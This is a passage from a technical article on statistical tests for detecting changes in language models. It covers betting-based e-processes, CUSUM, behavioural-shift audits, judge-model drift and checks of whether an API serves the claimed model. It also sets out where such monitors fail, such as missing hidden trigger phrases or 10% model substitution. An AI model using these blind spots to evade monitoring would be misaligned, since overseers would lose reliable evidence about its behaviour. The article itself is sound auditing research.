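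| Share of wealth staked | "Goblin", 2.75 times as common | "Gremlin", 1.52 times as common |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72 | 191 |
| 20% | 40 | 140 |
| 50% | 27 | wealth tends to shrink |
| 90% | wealth tends to shrink | wealth tends to shrink |

The new release wins about 60% of the bets on "gremlin", but a tester who stakes half their wealth each time tends to lose money, because a loss followed by a win leaves 75% of the original wealth. In 1956, John Kelly worked out what fraction of wealth to stake to make it grow fastest. At even odds, the fraction is $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability of winning. This gives 47% for "goblin" and 21% for "gremlin".

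A tester who doesn't know $p$ can divide the starting money among several stakes. If each of the four stakes in the table gets a quarter, the total reaches 20 once one of them has grown 80-fold. That takes at most about 39 prompts for "goblin" and 205 for "gremlin". Zhou, Xie and Liu also deal with an unknown $p$ this way, but average over a continuous range of stakes.

A betting-based test checks whether an update has changed a model's accuracy. A prompt counts as 1 if only the new version answers it correctly, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 otherwise. People have to label the answers, which is expensive, so a judge model first estimates every outcome and the human labels correct its errors. Labeling stops once the evidence shows that accuracy has improved, worsened or stayed within a chosen tolerance.

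Labeling mainly the prompts about which the judge is unsure can slow the test down. A prompt that the tester rarely selects must count for more when it is selected, or the estimate would be biased. If the judge is 99% sure that the new version is better on such a prompt and is wrong, the bettor could lose more than their entire wealth on one label. Every stake must be small to rule this out, so the wealth grows slowly even if no such label appears. Zhou, Xie and Liu found that a standard allocation of this kind needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. Their own method labels each prompt with a probability at least proportional to how far its outcome could fall below the judge's estimate.

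### Wald's test: when the size of the change is known

Abraham Wald's 1945 sequential test works very well if the tester knows what change to expect. It multiplies likelihood ratios, which compare how probable each observation is under two specific hypotheses. If the alternative is that "goblin" has become 2.75 times as common, a mention by the new release multiplies the running ratio by $0.733/0.5 = 1.47$ and a mention by the old release multiplies it by $0.267/0.5 = 0.53$. A bettor who stakes Kelly's 47% has their money multiplied by the same factors.

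Wald's test also has a lower limit, at which the tester stops and accepts that nothing has changed. It therefore controls both the chance of a false alarm and the chance of missing a change of the assumed size. For a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, Wald's approximate limits are 16 and 0.21. The test then needs about 17 differing prompts on average if "goblin" is 2.75 times as common, and about 11 if nothing has changed. No other test with the same error rates has a lower average in either case. A one-sided test of fixed size with those error rates needs 26 differing prompts.

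This advantage depends on the assumed size of the change. If the word is really 1.52 times as common, the ratio tends to fall, and the tester will wrongly accept "no change" about seven times in ten. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) treats Wald's likelihood ratio as an e-process and also notes that a fixed assumed rate can be a poor choice for detecting a different one. A tester searching a whole vocabulary doesn't know the size of each change in advance. Wald's test is hard to beat, though, for a known defect, such as a bug that would double the rate of refusals.

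### CUSUM and Page–Hinkley: when the change may come later

So far, the new release has differed from the old one from the first prompt. In a live service, the change may come after months of stable behavior, and a tester who has been betting throughout will have lost nearly all their wealth by then. With a stake of one half and no real difference between the releases, 100 differing prompts typically reduce the wealth to about 0.0000006. If "goblin" then becomes 2.75 times as common, it takes about 155 more such prompts for the wealth to reach 20.

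E. S. Page's CUSUM method, which he published in 1954 for industrial inspection, solves this by starting again whenever the evidence drops too low. In betting terms, the tester's wealth goes back up to 1 whenever it falls below 1:

$$M_t = \max(M_{t-1}, 1) \times (\text{payoff of bet } t)$$

Page's original version adds up the logarithms of Wald's likelihood ratios and resets the sum to zero whenever it becomes negative. Page–Hinkley is a related method that detects changes in an average. To detect a rise, it subtracts the average so far and a small allowance from each score, adds up the results, and raises an alarm when the sum is a set distance above its lowest point.

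These restarts give the tester money that was not won by betting, so Ville's inequality no longer applies and a false alarm will eventually occur. The tester can instead control the average time until a false alarm, called the average run length. For the betting version of CUSUM, a threshold of 10,000 guarantees an average of at least 10,000 observations before a false alarm.

Farran keeps Ville's stricter guarantee by dividing the starting money among bettors, one beginning at each possible time. The bettor who begins at observation $\tau$ gets a share of $1/(\tau(\tau+1))$, and the shares add up to 1. The table compares the methods when "goblin" becomes 2.75 times as common after 100 differing prompts and every bettor stakes half.

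| Method | Alarm threshold | Prompts needed after the change | Guarantee if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bettor from the start | 20 | about 155 | at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm |
| A new bettor at every prompt | 20 | about 109 | at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm |
| CUSUM | 20 | about 27 | at least 20 prompts on average before a false alarm |
| CUSUM | 10,000 | about 82 | at least 10,000 prompts on average before a false alarm |

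A company that monitors one product for years and can investigate an occasional false alarm may well prefer CUSUM. A regulator who will withdraw a model after a single alarm needs the stricter guarantee. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that if the tester knows the rates before and after the change, no other method with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM.

In Farran's benchmark, ADWIN, an older method without a lifetime guarantee, raised fewer false alarms than the e-process and detected changes faster. The benchmark used 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after it, and Farran ran the older methods with a software library's default settings. Page–Hinkley, another older method, raised a false alarm on 99.6% of the streams, probably because the default threshold didn't suit the scale of the data. ADWIN, which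 compares the older and newer parts of an adjustable window, raised one on 0.9% and detected an abrupt change after 27 observations on average, compared with 3.8% and 77 observations for the e-process. When the change affected only part of the data at first, the delays were 115 observations for ADWIN and 1,919 for the e-process. ADWIN's false alarms would accumulate on an endless stream, but if the stream's length is known, a tester can measure the false alarm rate and may reasonably choose the faster method.

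Betting also helps when the tester doesn't know what to measure. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly train a classifier to tell earlier texts from later ones and bet that the next text will look like the later group. The classifier can switch to detecting a different change without invalidating the test, because they set each bet before seeing the next text. To make the bets fair, they compare each new text with 30 texts from before the change. The guarantee on the average run length is approximate because 30 texts don't give the exact pre-change average, but false alarms stayed within the intended rate in their experiments.

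One experiment used clinical notes that an AI system drafted at the University of California, San Francisco, in the 60 days before and after a known model update. The adaptive detectors found the change sooner than detectors with a fixed measure. After the update, clinicians restructured the drafts or deleted redundant material less often, and rheumatologists confirmed that the notes had become better organized. In another experiment, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. A fixed detector given a description of this change in advance was still slow to detect it, because the description didn't correspond well to the numerical representation of the reviews.

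### An audit of altered models

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, applied betting to the question of whether a model still behaves like an earlier, approved version. They need only the models' answers, so an outside auditor could run the test through an API. The auditor first chooses a behavior score, a function that gives each answer a number from 0 to 1, such as its toxicity. The test then compares the distributions of the scores from the two models as follows:

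1. Give the next prompt to both models and score both answers. Call the original model's score $b$ and the current model's score $b'$.
2. Use a small neural network $\phi$, trained only on earlier pairs of scores, to convert each score into a number between −½ and ½.
3. Multiply the wealth by

$$\frac{1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

4. If the wealth has reached $1/\alpha$, stop and report a change. Otherwise, retrain the network on all the pairs so far and go on to the next prompt.

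The network is the learned betting function. It gives high numbers to scores that have been more typical of the original model and low numbers to scores more typical of the current one. This lets it detect changes that don't affect the average score, such as a model becoming milder in most answers and much more toxic in a few. If the two models' scores have the same distribution, $\phi(b)$ and $\phi(b')$ have the same average, so the bet is fair whatever the network has learned.

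The tolerance $\epsilon$ allows for small changes. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two models as the largest average difference $\phi(b) - \phi(b')$ that any permitted network could achieve. If the distance is at most $\epsilon$, the average payoff is at most $(1+\epsilon)/e^{\epsilon}$, which never exceeds 1. At $\epsilon = 0.0038$, dividing by $e^{\epsilon}$ reduces the wealth by less than 0.4% per prompt, but by a factor of about four million over 4,000 prompts, so the wealth can grow in the long run only if the distance is larger than the tolerance.

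For their first tests, the researchers set the tolerance to zero. They took Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, all trained to avoid harmful answers, and fine-tuned them on 50,000 unsafe responses, saving ten versions of each during training. An automatic classifier scored the toxicity of the answers. With up to 2,000 prompts per run, the test detected even the versions closest to the original Llama in almost 80% of runs. It needed fewer prompts to detect more heavily altered versions, and the results for Mistral and Gemma were similar.

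The false positive rates come from comparing each original model with itself, using different random seeds. They stayed below 5%, but each is based on only 24 runs. A single false alarm in 24 runs is a rate of 4.2%, and it is compatible with a true rate as high as 21%, so the mathematical guarantee is stronger evidence of a low false positive rate than the experiment is.

The small number of runs also weakens a comparison with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test of whether two samples have the same distribution. Richter and colleagues repeated this test after every batch of 25 prompts, up to 160 times per run. It raised false alarms in two of 24 runs for Llama, two for Gemma and none for Mistral, while the betting test raised one for Llama and none for the others. Repeating the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test this many times would normally produce false alarms much more often. They may have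 been rare here because both samples came from the same prompts. Scores on the same prompt tend to be similar, so the samples differ less by chance than the test assumes.

In the next experiment, they fine-tuned Llama on five sets of ordinary tasks and checked whether this changed its toxicity. Toxicity rose in all five versions. The version trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences moved further from the original than a Llama model that someone else had trained to refuse less. As a tolerance, the researchers used the distance between Llama and the same model with different sampling settings, 0.0038. The test still detected all five versions in every run. As they raised the tolerance toward a version's estimated distance from the original, the test detected that version less often. In two cases where the tolerance exceeded the estimated distance, it raised an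 alarm in three of 24 runs. If the true alarm rate were 5%, three or more alarms would occur about 12% of the time.

The translation results depended heavily on the tolerance. Llama 3 8B had an average BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, of 0.168 with a simple prompt and 0.177 with examples in the prompt. The distance between these two conditions, 0.0072, became the tolerance. Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model, scored 0.297, and the test distinguished it from Llama in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 prompts. With the larger Llama 3 70B, examples in the prompt raised the score from 0.079 to 0.121, so the same procedure gave a tolerance of 0.0604. The larger Aya model scored 0.123, 55% above Llama with the simple prompt, but the test did not detect a change in any of ten runs. An auditor who wanted to detect improvements of that size would have needed a smaller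 tolerance.

The distance is also hard to estimate. For the more heavily altered models, the estimates kept rising as the network was given more data and hadn't leveled off when the data ran out. A tolerance of 0.0038 therefore has a clear meaning only for a particular network and amount of data.

The main limit on finding unexpected habits is that someone has to choose the behavior score first. A toxicity score wouldn't pick up mentions of goblins. An auditor could score answers 1 if they contain "goblin" and 0 otherwise, but only after suspecting the word. The network can take several scores at once, though with a single tolerance for all of them. The test also isn't designed to detect isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger phrase that affects almost no ordinary prompts. Some behaviors, such as deception, may not have a reliable score yet.

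### When the judge model changes

Many behavior scores come from a judge model, which its provider can also replace. If a product's average score falls after such a replacement, the product itself may be no worse. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell whether the product or the judge changed.

Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside a fixed collection of answers that people have already scored. These are the anchor items. The current judge rescores one of them at regular intervals, and a betting test tracks the gap between its score and the human one. The anchor answers and the human scores never change, so a lasting shift in the gap must come from the judge. To detect a harsher judge, for example, the wealth is multiplied each time by

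$$1 + \lambda\,(q_0 - g)$$

where $g$ is the gap, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, $q_0$ is its average under the original judge, and $\lambda$ is the stake. A separate betting test watches the scores of the product's new answers for a fall in quality.

A harsher judge lowers those scores as well, so both tests may raise an alarm. After the product's test raises an alarm, Li therefore waits for a set number of items, called the guard window. If the anchors' test has also raised an alarm by the end of the window, Li concludes that the judge changed, and otherwise that the product did. With a window of 300 items, Li would wait until item 900 to decide the cause of a product alarm at item 600.

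Li tried this on streams of 1,200 items drawn from two public datasets, one of chatbot answers and one of summaries, with a change at item 300. The judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one condition, Li replaced it with Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose scores were mostly 0.02 to 0.07 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. In another, Li kept the same judge but gave it a stricter scoring prompt. A third used an artificial drop of 0.25. Li used 200 anchor items, rescored one at every fifth position, and gave the same anchor scores to three detection methods. Each condition had 60 runs.

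| Method | Alarms with no change | Lenient judge detected | Stricter prompt detected | Artificial drop detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting test | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 97% / 100% | 97% / 100% |
| Repeated z-test | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% |
| Calibrated Page–Hinkley | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 65% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

In each cell, the first figure is for chatbot answers and the second for summaries. The z-test, an ordinary test of averages, ran at the 0.05 level on a moving window after every new anchor score, which Li describes as the industry's default practice. It raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams of chatbot answers and 67% of those of summaries, so an alarm from it is almost no evidence of a real change. It missed real changes in 16 of the 60 runs on chatbot answers and 10 of the 60 on summaries, in every case because it had already raised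 an alarm before the change happened.

Page–Hinkley did much better because Li set its threshold on 60 separate unchanged streams, aiming for a 10% false alarm rate. It found every artificial drop. But it caught the lenient judge in only 8% of runs on chatbot answers, no more often than it raised an alarm when nothing had changed. A different allowance for small deviations might have detected such a slight shift more often, so this result doesn't show how well the method works in general. A threshold set on one group of streams may also produce more false alarms than intended on another. In Li's tests of the product monitor, the same calibration led to false alarm rates on new streams of 11.7% for Page–Hinkley and 26.7% for Shiryaev–Roberts, a relative of CUSUM.

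The attribution rule worked when the anchors' test raised its alarm soon enough. Li ran 120 streams of chatbot answers with the stricter prompt, half of which also contained a real decline in the product. The rule wrongly attributed the change to the product alone in 29 streams with a guard window of 50 items, and in 10 with a window of 300. For summaries, where the prompt lowered scores more, the longer window reduced the errors from 5 to none. With only 50 anchors and one rescoring every 20 items, the product's test usually raised its alarm long before the anchors' test did. As a result, the rule attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on chatbot answers in which the only change was the artificial drop applied to the judge.

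When the product and the judge both change, the rule reports only the judge's change. Li chose this because a changed judge makes the product's scores unreliable, but a real decline can then go unreported until the team has rescored everything. Xie similarly notes that in monitoring generally, a team may have to suspend its old calibration after an alarm and rebuild it under the new conditions. The lenient judge is also an easier case than it looks, because the product's test checks only for falling scores, so a more generous judge couldn't have triggered it. All of the streams were simulated from saved scores, whereas in real use a change in what people ask for could also lower the scores and be mistaken for a decline in the product.

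Li's experiments also compared testing all topics together with testing each one separately. The simulated decline in the product affected only the helpfulness of creative writing, one of six topics among the chatbot answers. When the decline was mild, the pooled test never detected it, even with the main judge scoring 30% of the answers. Separate tests for each topic detected it in 73% of runs with the same amount of scoring. Li's tests tolerate a fall of 0.05 in the average score, to allow for error in the baseline. If the six topics were equally common and the pooled test had the same tolerance, one topic's score would have to fall by more than 0.3 to lower the overall average by more than 0.05. The Nerdy personality's share of ChatGPT's goblins was hard to see in the overall average for the same reason.

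Separating the topics requires a threshold only six times higher, which takes about 16 more differing prompts to reach in the "goblin" example. The larger drawback is that each topic provides only part of the data. Li decided against dividing the 200 anchors by topic because each topic would have only about 33, and a change that affected only the judge's scoring of code would take longer to detect.

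## Testing whether an API still serves the same model

Richter and colleagues tested for a shift in one chosen score, such as toxicity. Customers who use a model through an API often want to know more broadly whether it is still the same model. Many companies host open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run. A host can save money without telling customers by storing the weights at lower precision (quantization) or by substituting a smaller model. On most days nothing has changed, so a detected difference is informative.

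### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample problem. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the API and to a reference, then tests whether both sets of answers could have come from one probability distribution. The reference is either the published weights run on a trusted machine or the same API at an earlier date.

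Counting identical answers doesn't work with small samples, because a model rarely writes the same 50-token passage twice. Gao and colleagues instead measure how similar the answers are, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between distributions on which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, base several statistical tests. The MMD depends on a kernel $k$, a function that scores the similarity of two items:

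$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_P')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y_Q, y_Q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_Q)]$$

The first term is the average similarity between two answers from the reference $P$, the second is the average similarity between two answers from the API $Q$, and the third compares one answer from each. If the distributions are the same, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. The string kernel that worked best counts the positions where two answers have the same token.

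Suppose the prompt is "The cat sat on", and each source completes it four times with three words.

| Reference | API |
|---|---|
| the old mat | a red rug |
| the old mat | a red rug |
| the old rug | a red mat |
| the red mat | the red rug |

1. Compare every pair of reference answers. The first two match in all three positions, while "the old rug" and "the red mat" match only in "the". The six pairs average 2 matches.
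2. Do the same for the API. Its six pairs also average 2.
3. Compare each reference answer with each API answer. These 16 pairs have 14 matches, an average of 0.875.
4. The MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.875 = 2.25.
5. Pool the eight answers, divide them into two groups of four in every possible way, and recalculate. Of the 70 divisions, only the original and its mirror image reach 2.25. The next highest value is 1.67. The permutation p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 0.029.

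With larger samples, the tester uses random shuffles or, if the reference model takes little compute to run, draws pairs of fresh samples from it and counts how often they differ as much as the original two samples. The full test compares only answers to the same prompt and averages the results over all prompts.

This kernel misses some differences between models. If one model writes "old mat" and "red rug" equally often and another writes "old rug" and "red mat" equally often, the MMD is zero, though the two never give the same answer. An extra word at the start also shifts every later word out of position. Gao and colleagues accept these weaknesses because kernels that can detect any difference may need far more samples.

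### An audit of 31 endpoints

Gao and colleagues first measured the test's power on known alterations of five open models. They used 25 Wikipedia fragments in five languages as prompts and limited answers to 50 tokens. With an average of ten answers per prompt, or 250 from each source, the median power against quantized and watermarked versions was 77.4%. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-made.) Power was much lower against 16-bit precision, the mildest alteration. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code.

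Commercial APIs often return plain text instead of tokens, so the test must then compare characters, which reduces its power. With Llama 3.1 8B as the reference, the test detected a 4-bit version of the model every time but an 8-bit version only 7% of the time. It detected a swap to Llama 3 8B, the previous release of the same size, 76% of the time.

"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests from summer 2024 of 31 endpoints at nine providers, covering four Llama models. Each test used ten samples and a significance threshold of 0.01. An endpoint failed if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision and 16-bit weights in at least half of the runs. Eleven failed: all four at Perplexity, three at Amazon, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Each audit cost less than $1.

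A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. All four of Together AI's endpoints passed, although the company had disclosed that it used quantization. With 7% power against an 8-bit version, a pass does not rule quantization out. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, which the paper discloses.)

### Features of the text

*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares features such as word count, sentiment and vocabulary diversity. For each feature, it uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 40% of the old answers and 25% of the new ones have at most 100 words, the gap is at least 15 percentage points. The method needs only text, but it needs a large amount. At GPT-4.1 prices of $12 per million output tokens, 11,000 texts like those in the paper would cost roughly $14 to $37.

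The researchers simulated a gradual switch by mixing texts from OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and its successor, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. With 11,000 texts per sample, comparing word counts distinguished 97% of pairs of mixtures that differed by 3 percentage points, but none that differed by 2. With 22,000 texts, it distinguished 84% of pairs that differed by 2 points. Testing all the features with a Bonferroni correction distinguished every pair that differed by at least 4 points with the smaller samples and 3 with the larger ones, and didn't require choosing the best feature in advance.

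These results depend on how different the two models were. With 11,000 texts per sample, a gap in cumulative share must be about 1.8 points to be significant at the 0.05 level. Replacing 3% of the texts can move that share by at most 3 points, so only a feature on which the models differ greatly can produce a significant gap. The newer model's texts were about 2.7 times as long, which made word count unusually effective for detecting the change. The paired samples also appear to have shared most of their texts. In a related test on mixtures that differed by 1 point, the two p-values were 1.000 and 0.995, which would be very unlikely with independent samples. Independent samples would vary more by chance, so the boundary between detectable and undetectable changes would be less sharp.

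Unlike the MMD, a feature test shows which property of the outputs changed. In another experiment, Dima and colleagues added a line to Llama 3 70B's system prompt that told it to ignore the statement "You are the darkest and saddest LLM ever." Average sentiment in 3,000 invented book reviews fell from 0.584 to 0.420, on a scale from −1 to 1. When the statement said "brightest and happiest" instead, sentiment still fell, to 0.480. A test that reports only whether the outputs differ would not have shown that the cheerful version also lowered sentiment.

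### Tests that need only one token

Chauvin and colleagues made monitoring much cheaper by using the log probabilities that some APIs return for the 5 to 20 most likely next tokens. Their program sends the letter "x", requests one token of output, and repeats this over time. Server load makes the values fluctuate, so the program averages each token's log probability within each period, then takes the mean absolute difference between the two periods' averages across tokens. If the average for "Hello" moves from −0.50 to −0.53 and the average for "Hi" from −1.20 to −1.15, the result is 0.04. A permutation test gives the p-value for this difference.

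The researchers compared methods on 290 altered copies of five small models, using AUC, the probability that an altered copy gets a higher score than an unaltered one. Guessing gives 0.5. Log-probability tracking had an AUC of 0.915, and Model Equality Testing had 0.670. Tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly sampling would cost $0.14 a year for tracking and $146 for Model Equality Testing. These prices cover one answer per prompt per hour, so either method needs ten hours to collect ten answers per prompt.

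The main limitation is access to log probabilities. Only 23% of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. Alarms are also hard to confirm. The researchers suspected 37 changes during live monitoring. When they asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a method that is nearly as sensitive but needs only the text of the answers. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. Suppose an update raises one token's score, the logarithm of its relative probability, by 0.01. At temperature 1, that token's share of the answers rises from 50% to 50.25%, and detecting this with 80% power would take more than 600,000 answers from each period. At temperature 0, the same update makes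 the model choose that token every time.

To find border inputs, a program sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that get more than one answer. An unchanged model keeps giving different answers to these prompts because rounding and server load affect each request differently, as they did with Feynman's birthplace. The program records 50 answers to each of five border inputs, then periodically collects three more and compares them with the originals. On a larger set of altered models, this worked about as well as log-probability tracking. The researchers found border inputs for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They then monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected changes in eight, including the Mistral redirect at Together AI.

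| Test | Access needed | Approximate cost | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD with a string kernel | Text | Under $1 per audit, or $146 a year for hourly sampling | AUC 0.67 on altered small models |
| Text features | Text | $14 to $37 per sample of 11,000 | A 3-point change in a mixture of two very different models |
| Log probabilities | Log probabilities of one token | $0.14 a year for hourly sampling | AUC 0.915, and detects a single fine-tuning step |
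| Border inputs | Text at temperature 0 | $2.20 a year for hourly sampling | AUC 0.90 overall, 0.87 for a single fine-tuning step |

### Honest providers also change things

A very sensitive test flags changes that few customers would mind. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends 800 short requests at regular intervals and compares the first tokens of the answers. In controlled trials, the next hourly check detected every change of model, precision or serving software, while a temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect. In December 2025, the system correctly flagged a change at the provider Parasail. The model was the same, but the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

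*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, therefore allows for 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of temperature, precision, repetition penalties and system prompts. With this allowance, an adapted version of Model Equality Testing had no power to detect a provider that answered 10% of 200 requests with a cheaper model. This is partly because the MMD is a squared distance, so replacing 10% of the answers produces only 1% of the squared distance that replacing all of them would.

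*API-TAIL* describes a test that requires the claimed model's weights. A program calculates how improbable each answer is under that model, adjusts for temperature, and counts the answers that remain improbable. With 200 requests, the test detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But with ordinary user settings, it detected 10% substitution of Qwen3.6-27B for the newer Qwen3.8-27B 0% of the time when the older model's answers came from its developer's own platform, and 69% of the time when they came from another provider.

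### Two releases that are known to differ

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask a model to choose from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colors, and compare how often it chooses each one. With 250 requests, they could distinguish 16 current models from one another, including GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna. For the four models whose costs they analyzed, an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, after a one-time reference sample that cost up to $0.96.

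Greater sensitivity doesn't help here, because a tiny p-value neither identifies the new habits nor shows whether they matter. A test that can detect one step of fine-tuning will reject equality for almost any update. But a habit that users notice can leave an overall distance almost unchanged. Suppose mentions of "goblin" rise from 1 to 2.75 per 10,000 answers and nothing else changes. The rise affects 0.0175% of answers, and squaring that share gives about 0.00000003. Even if the goblin answers had nothing in common with the others, the MMD would be at most twice this, on a scale where an answer's similarity to itself is 1.

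The distance is more useful for comparing whole updates. Gao and colleagues found that Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 were close together, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo and a preview of GPT-4 were far apart. They also found that Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was 0.03 from the published weights, about as far as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. A developer could calculate the distance between successive releases, using the same prompts and kernel each time, to see which updates were unusually large and examine those first. Comparing a model with itself would show how much of each distance is sampling noise.

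A large distance doesn't necessarily mean a large change in quality. On a set of programming tasks, differences in distance explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. Perplexity's Llama 3.1 8B and a 4-bit version of the same model both solved fewer than 10% of the tasks, but the distance between them was large because one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense.

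Testers can also use equality tests to check their samples before looking for particular habits. Collecting 90,000 responses may take days, and a company can replace the model behind a name like "chat-latest" during that time. Comparing the first day's answers with the last day's would show whether the sample mixes two models. A provider may also redirect an old model's name to its successor. A tester trying to compare the two releases would then be comparing one model with itself and would wrongly conclude that nothing has drifted. An equality test that finds no difference between the two names is a warning sign of this problem.

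Miao and colleagues' method can also suggest which model is answering. In simulations, five answers to each of five prompts were enough to pick the right model from 15 candidates 98% of the time. In *One Token Is Enough*, Brückner (2026) compared one-token answers from 165 models for under $35. At the threshold where the false-match and false-mismatch rates were equal, both were 7.3%.

An alarm doesn't prove that the weights changed. When Miao and colleagues added instructions such as answering in lowercase, DeepSeek Flash failed at least 99% of its audits, although the weights were the same. Testers studying drift still need to know about such a change, because they might otherwise attribute its effects to the new release.

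The string-kernel distance can also help a tester find out what changed. Because it is an average over prompts, the tester can calculate each prompt's contribution and read the answers to those that contribute most. This shows where two releases differ, but the tester still has to describe the difference and test whether it holds for other prompts.

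## Letting a language model propose the differences, then testing them

A distance between two sets of answers measures how much they differ, and a language model can describe how. The model reads answers from both releases and states a difference in plain words, such as "the new release more often answers personal questions like a clinician". A judge model then checks the statement against answers that weren't used to write it. This approach works well for habits that have no fixed wording, which word counts easily miss.

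Suppose a new release is warmer, and the warmth can appear as any of 50 phrasings, each of which rises from 0.1% of answers to 0.2%. In 1,000 answers from each release, each phrasing would appear about once in the old sample and twice in the new one, so no keyness score would single it out. If no answer contains more than one phrasing, the share of warm answers rises from 5% to 10%, a difference of more than four standard errors. A judge that recognized all 50 phrasings as warmth would easily detect the change.

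The test has to use new answers, because two small samples will always differ in some way by chance. Suppose two samples of 20 answers each come from the same unchanged release, and 1,000 unrelated features each occur in half of all answers. About two of these features will appear in at least ten more answers from one sample than from the other, for example 15 against 5. A statement based on one of them would sound convincing, but on new answers it would predict the source no better than chance.

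### From paired answers to a tested statement

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, compare a model with an altered version of itself. Their pipeline works as follows:

1. Group the prompts by topic, and have both models answer all of them. One collection, Persona, already has 135 groups of 1,000 statements each, on traits such as agreeableness or interest in science. For two others, a program groups prompts with similar meanings.
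2. Divide each group's prompts into a set for proposing differences and a set for testing them. All answers to one prompt stay in the same set, so that near-copies of an answer can't appear in both.
3. Give GPT-5 about 20 answers from each model, taken from the proposal set. It writes one statement of at most 100 words about how they differ, with instructions to favor content over style and formatting.
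4. Give a cheaper judge model, from the Qwen family, the statement and a single prompt and answer from the test set, without naming the source. The judge rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the statement's description of the original model. Repeat this for 80 to 400 answers, half from each model.
5. Compare the two models' scores with a one-sided Mann–Whitney test, the rank test described earlier for word rates, and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% to all the statements from one prompt collection.

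The effect size is the AUC, here the probability that a random answer from the original model scores higher than a random answer from the altered one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. If three original answers score 80, 60 and 55 and three altered ones score 58, 50 and 20, the original answer scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, for an AUC of 0.89.

With $N$ judgments in total, the standard error of the AUC is about $1/\sqrt{3N}$ when the models don't differ. With 120 judgments it is 0.053, and a statement would need an AUC of about 0.68 to pass a Bonferroni correction for 135 tests. With 400 judgments, 0.60 would be enough. Benjamini–Hochberg is more lenient when many statements pass. If 108 of 135 pass, the largest passing p-value can be as high as 0.04, which corresponds to an AUC of only 0.59 with 120 judgments. A statement can therefore be validated even if it separates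 the models only slightly better than chance.

### Planted personas and real alterations

Pope and colleagues checked whether the pipeline finds known changes by instructing Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Hindu, a narcissist or someone interested in music. They tested 36 personas, four times each, and compared the answers with those of the same model without the instruction. They left out prompts about the assigned trait, so the pipeline had to recognize a Hindu persona from its answers to questions about, say, immigration or power.

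Of the 35 statements in each run, 34.6 passed the test on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro then marked the statements that named the planted persona, and it marked at least one in every run. That standard is lenient, because a matcher that wrongly marked 5% of statements would find at least one match among 35 about 83% of the time. The average share of matching statements, 65%, is more informative. It ranged from 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which the model tended not to express, to 88% for a desire to influence the world. Two of the researchers judged 60 statements by hand, half of which Gemini had marked as matches, and agreed with Gemini about as often as with each other.

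The other 35% of statements described related or less specific traits instead of the persona, yet nearly all of them passed, with an average AUC of 0.90. A statement can therefore reliably separate two models without naming the change that someone made. An instruction to adopt a persona is also a much larger change than most updates.

Pope and colleagues then examined three changes whose side effects nobody had planted. The table shows the number of statements that passed, averaged over three runs.

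| Alteration | Persona (135 statements) | Openings of Wikipedia sentences (50) | TruthfulQA, questions that invite misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Llama 3 8B with ten facts edited | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Llama 2 7B trained to forget Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

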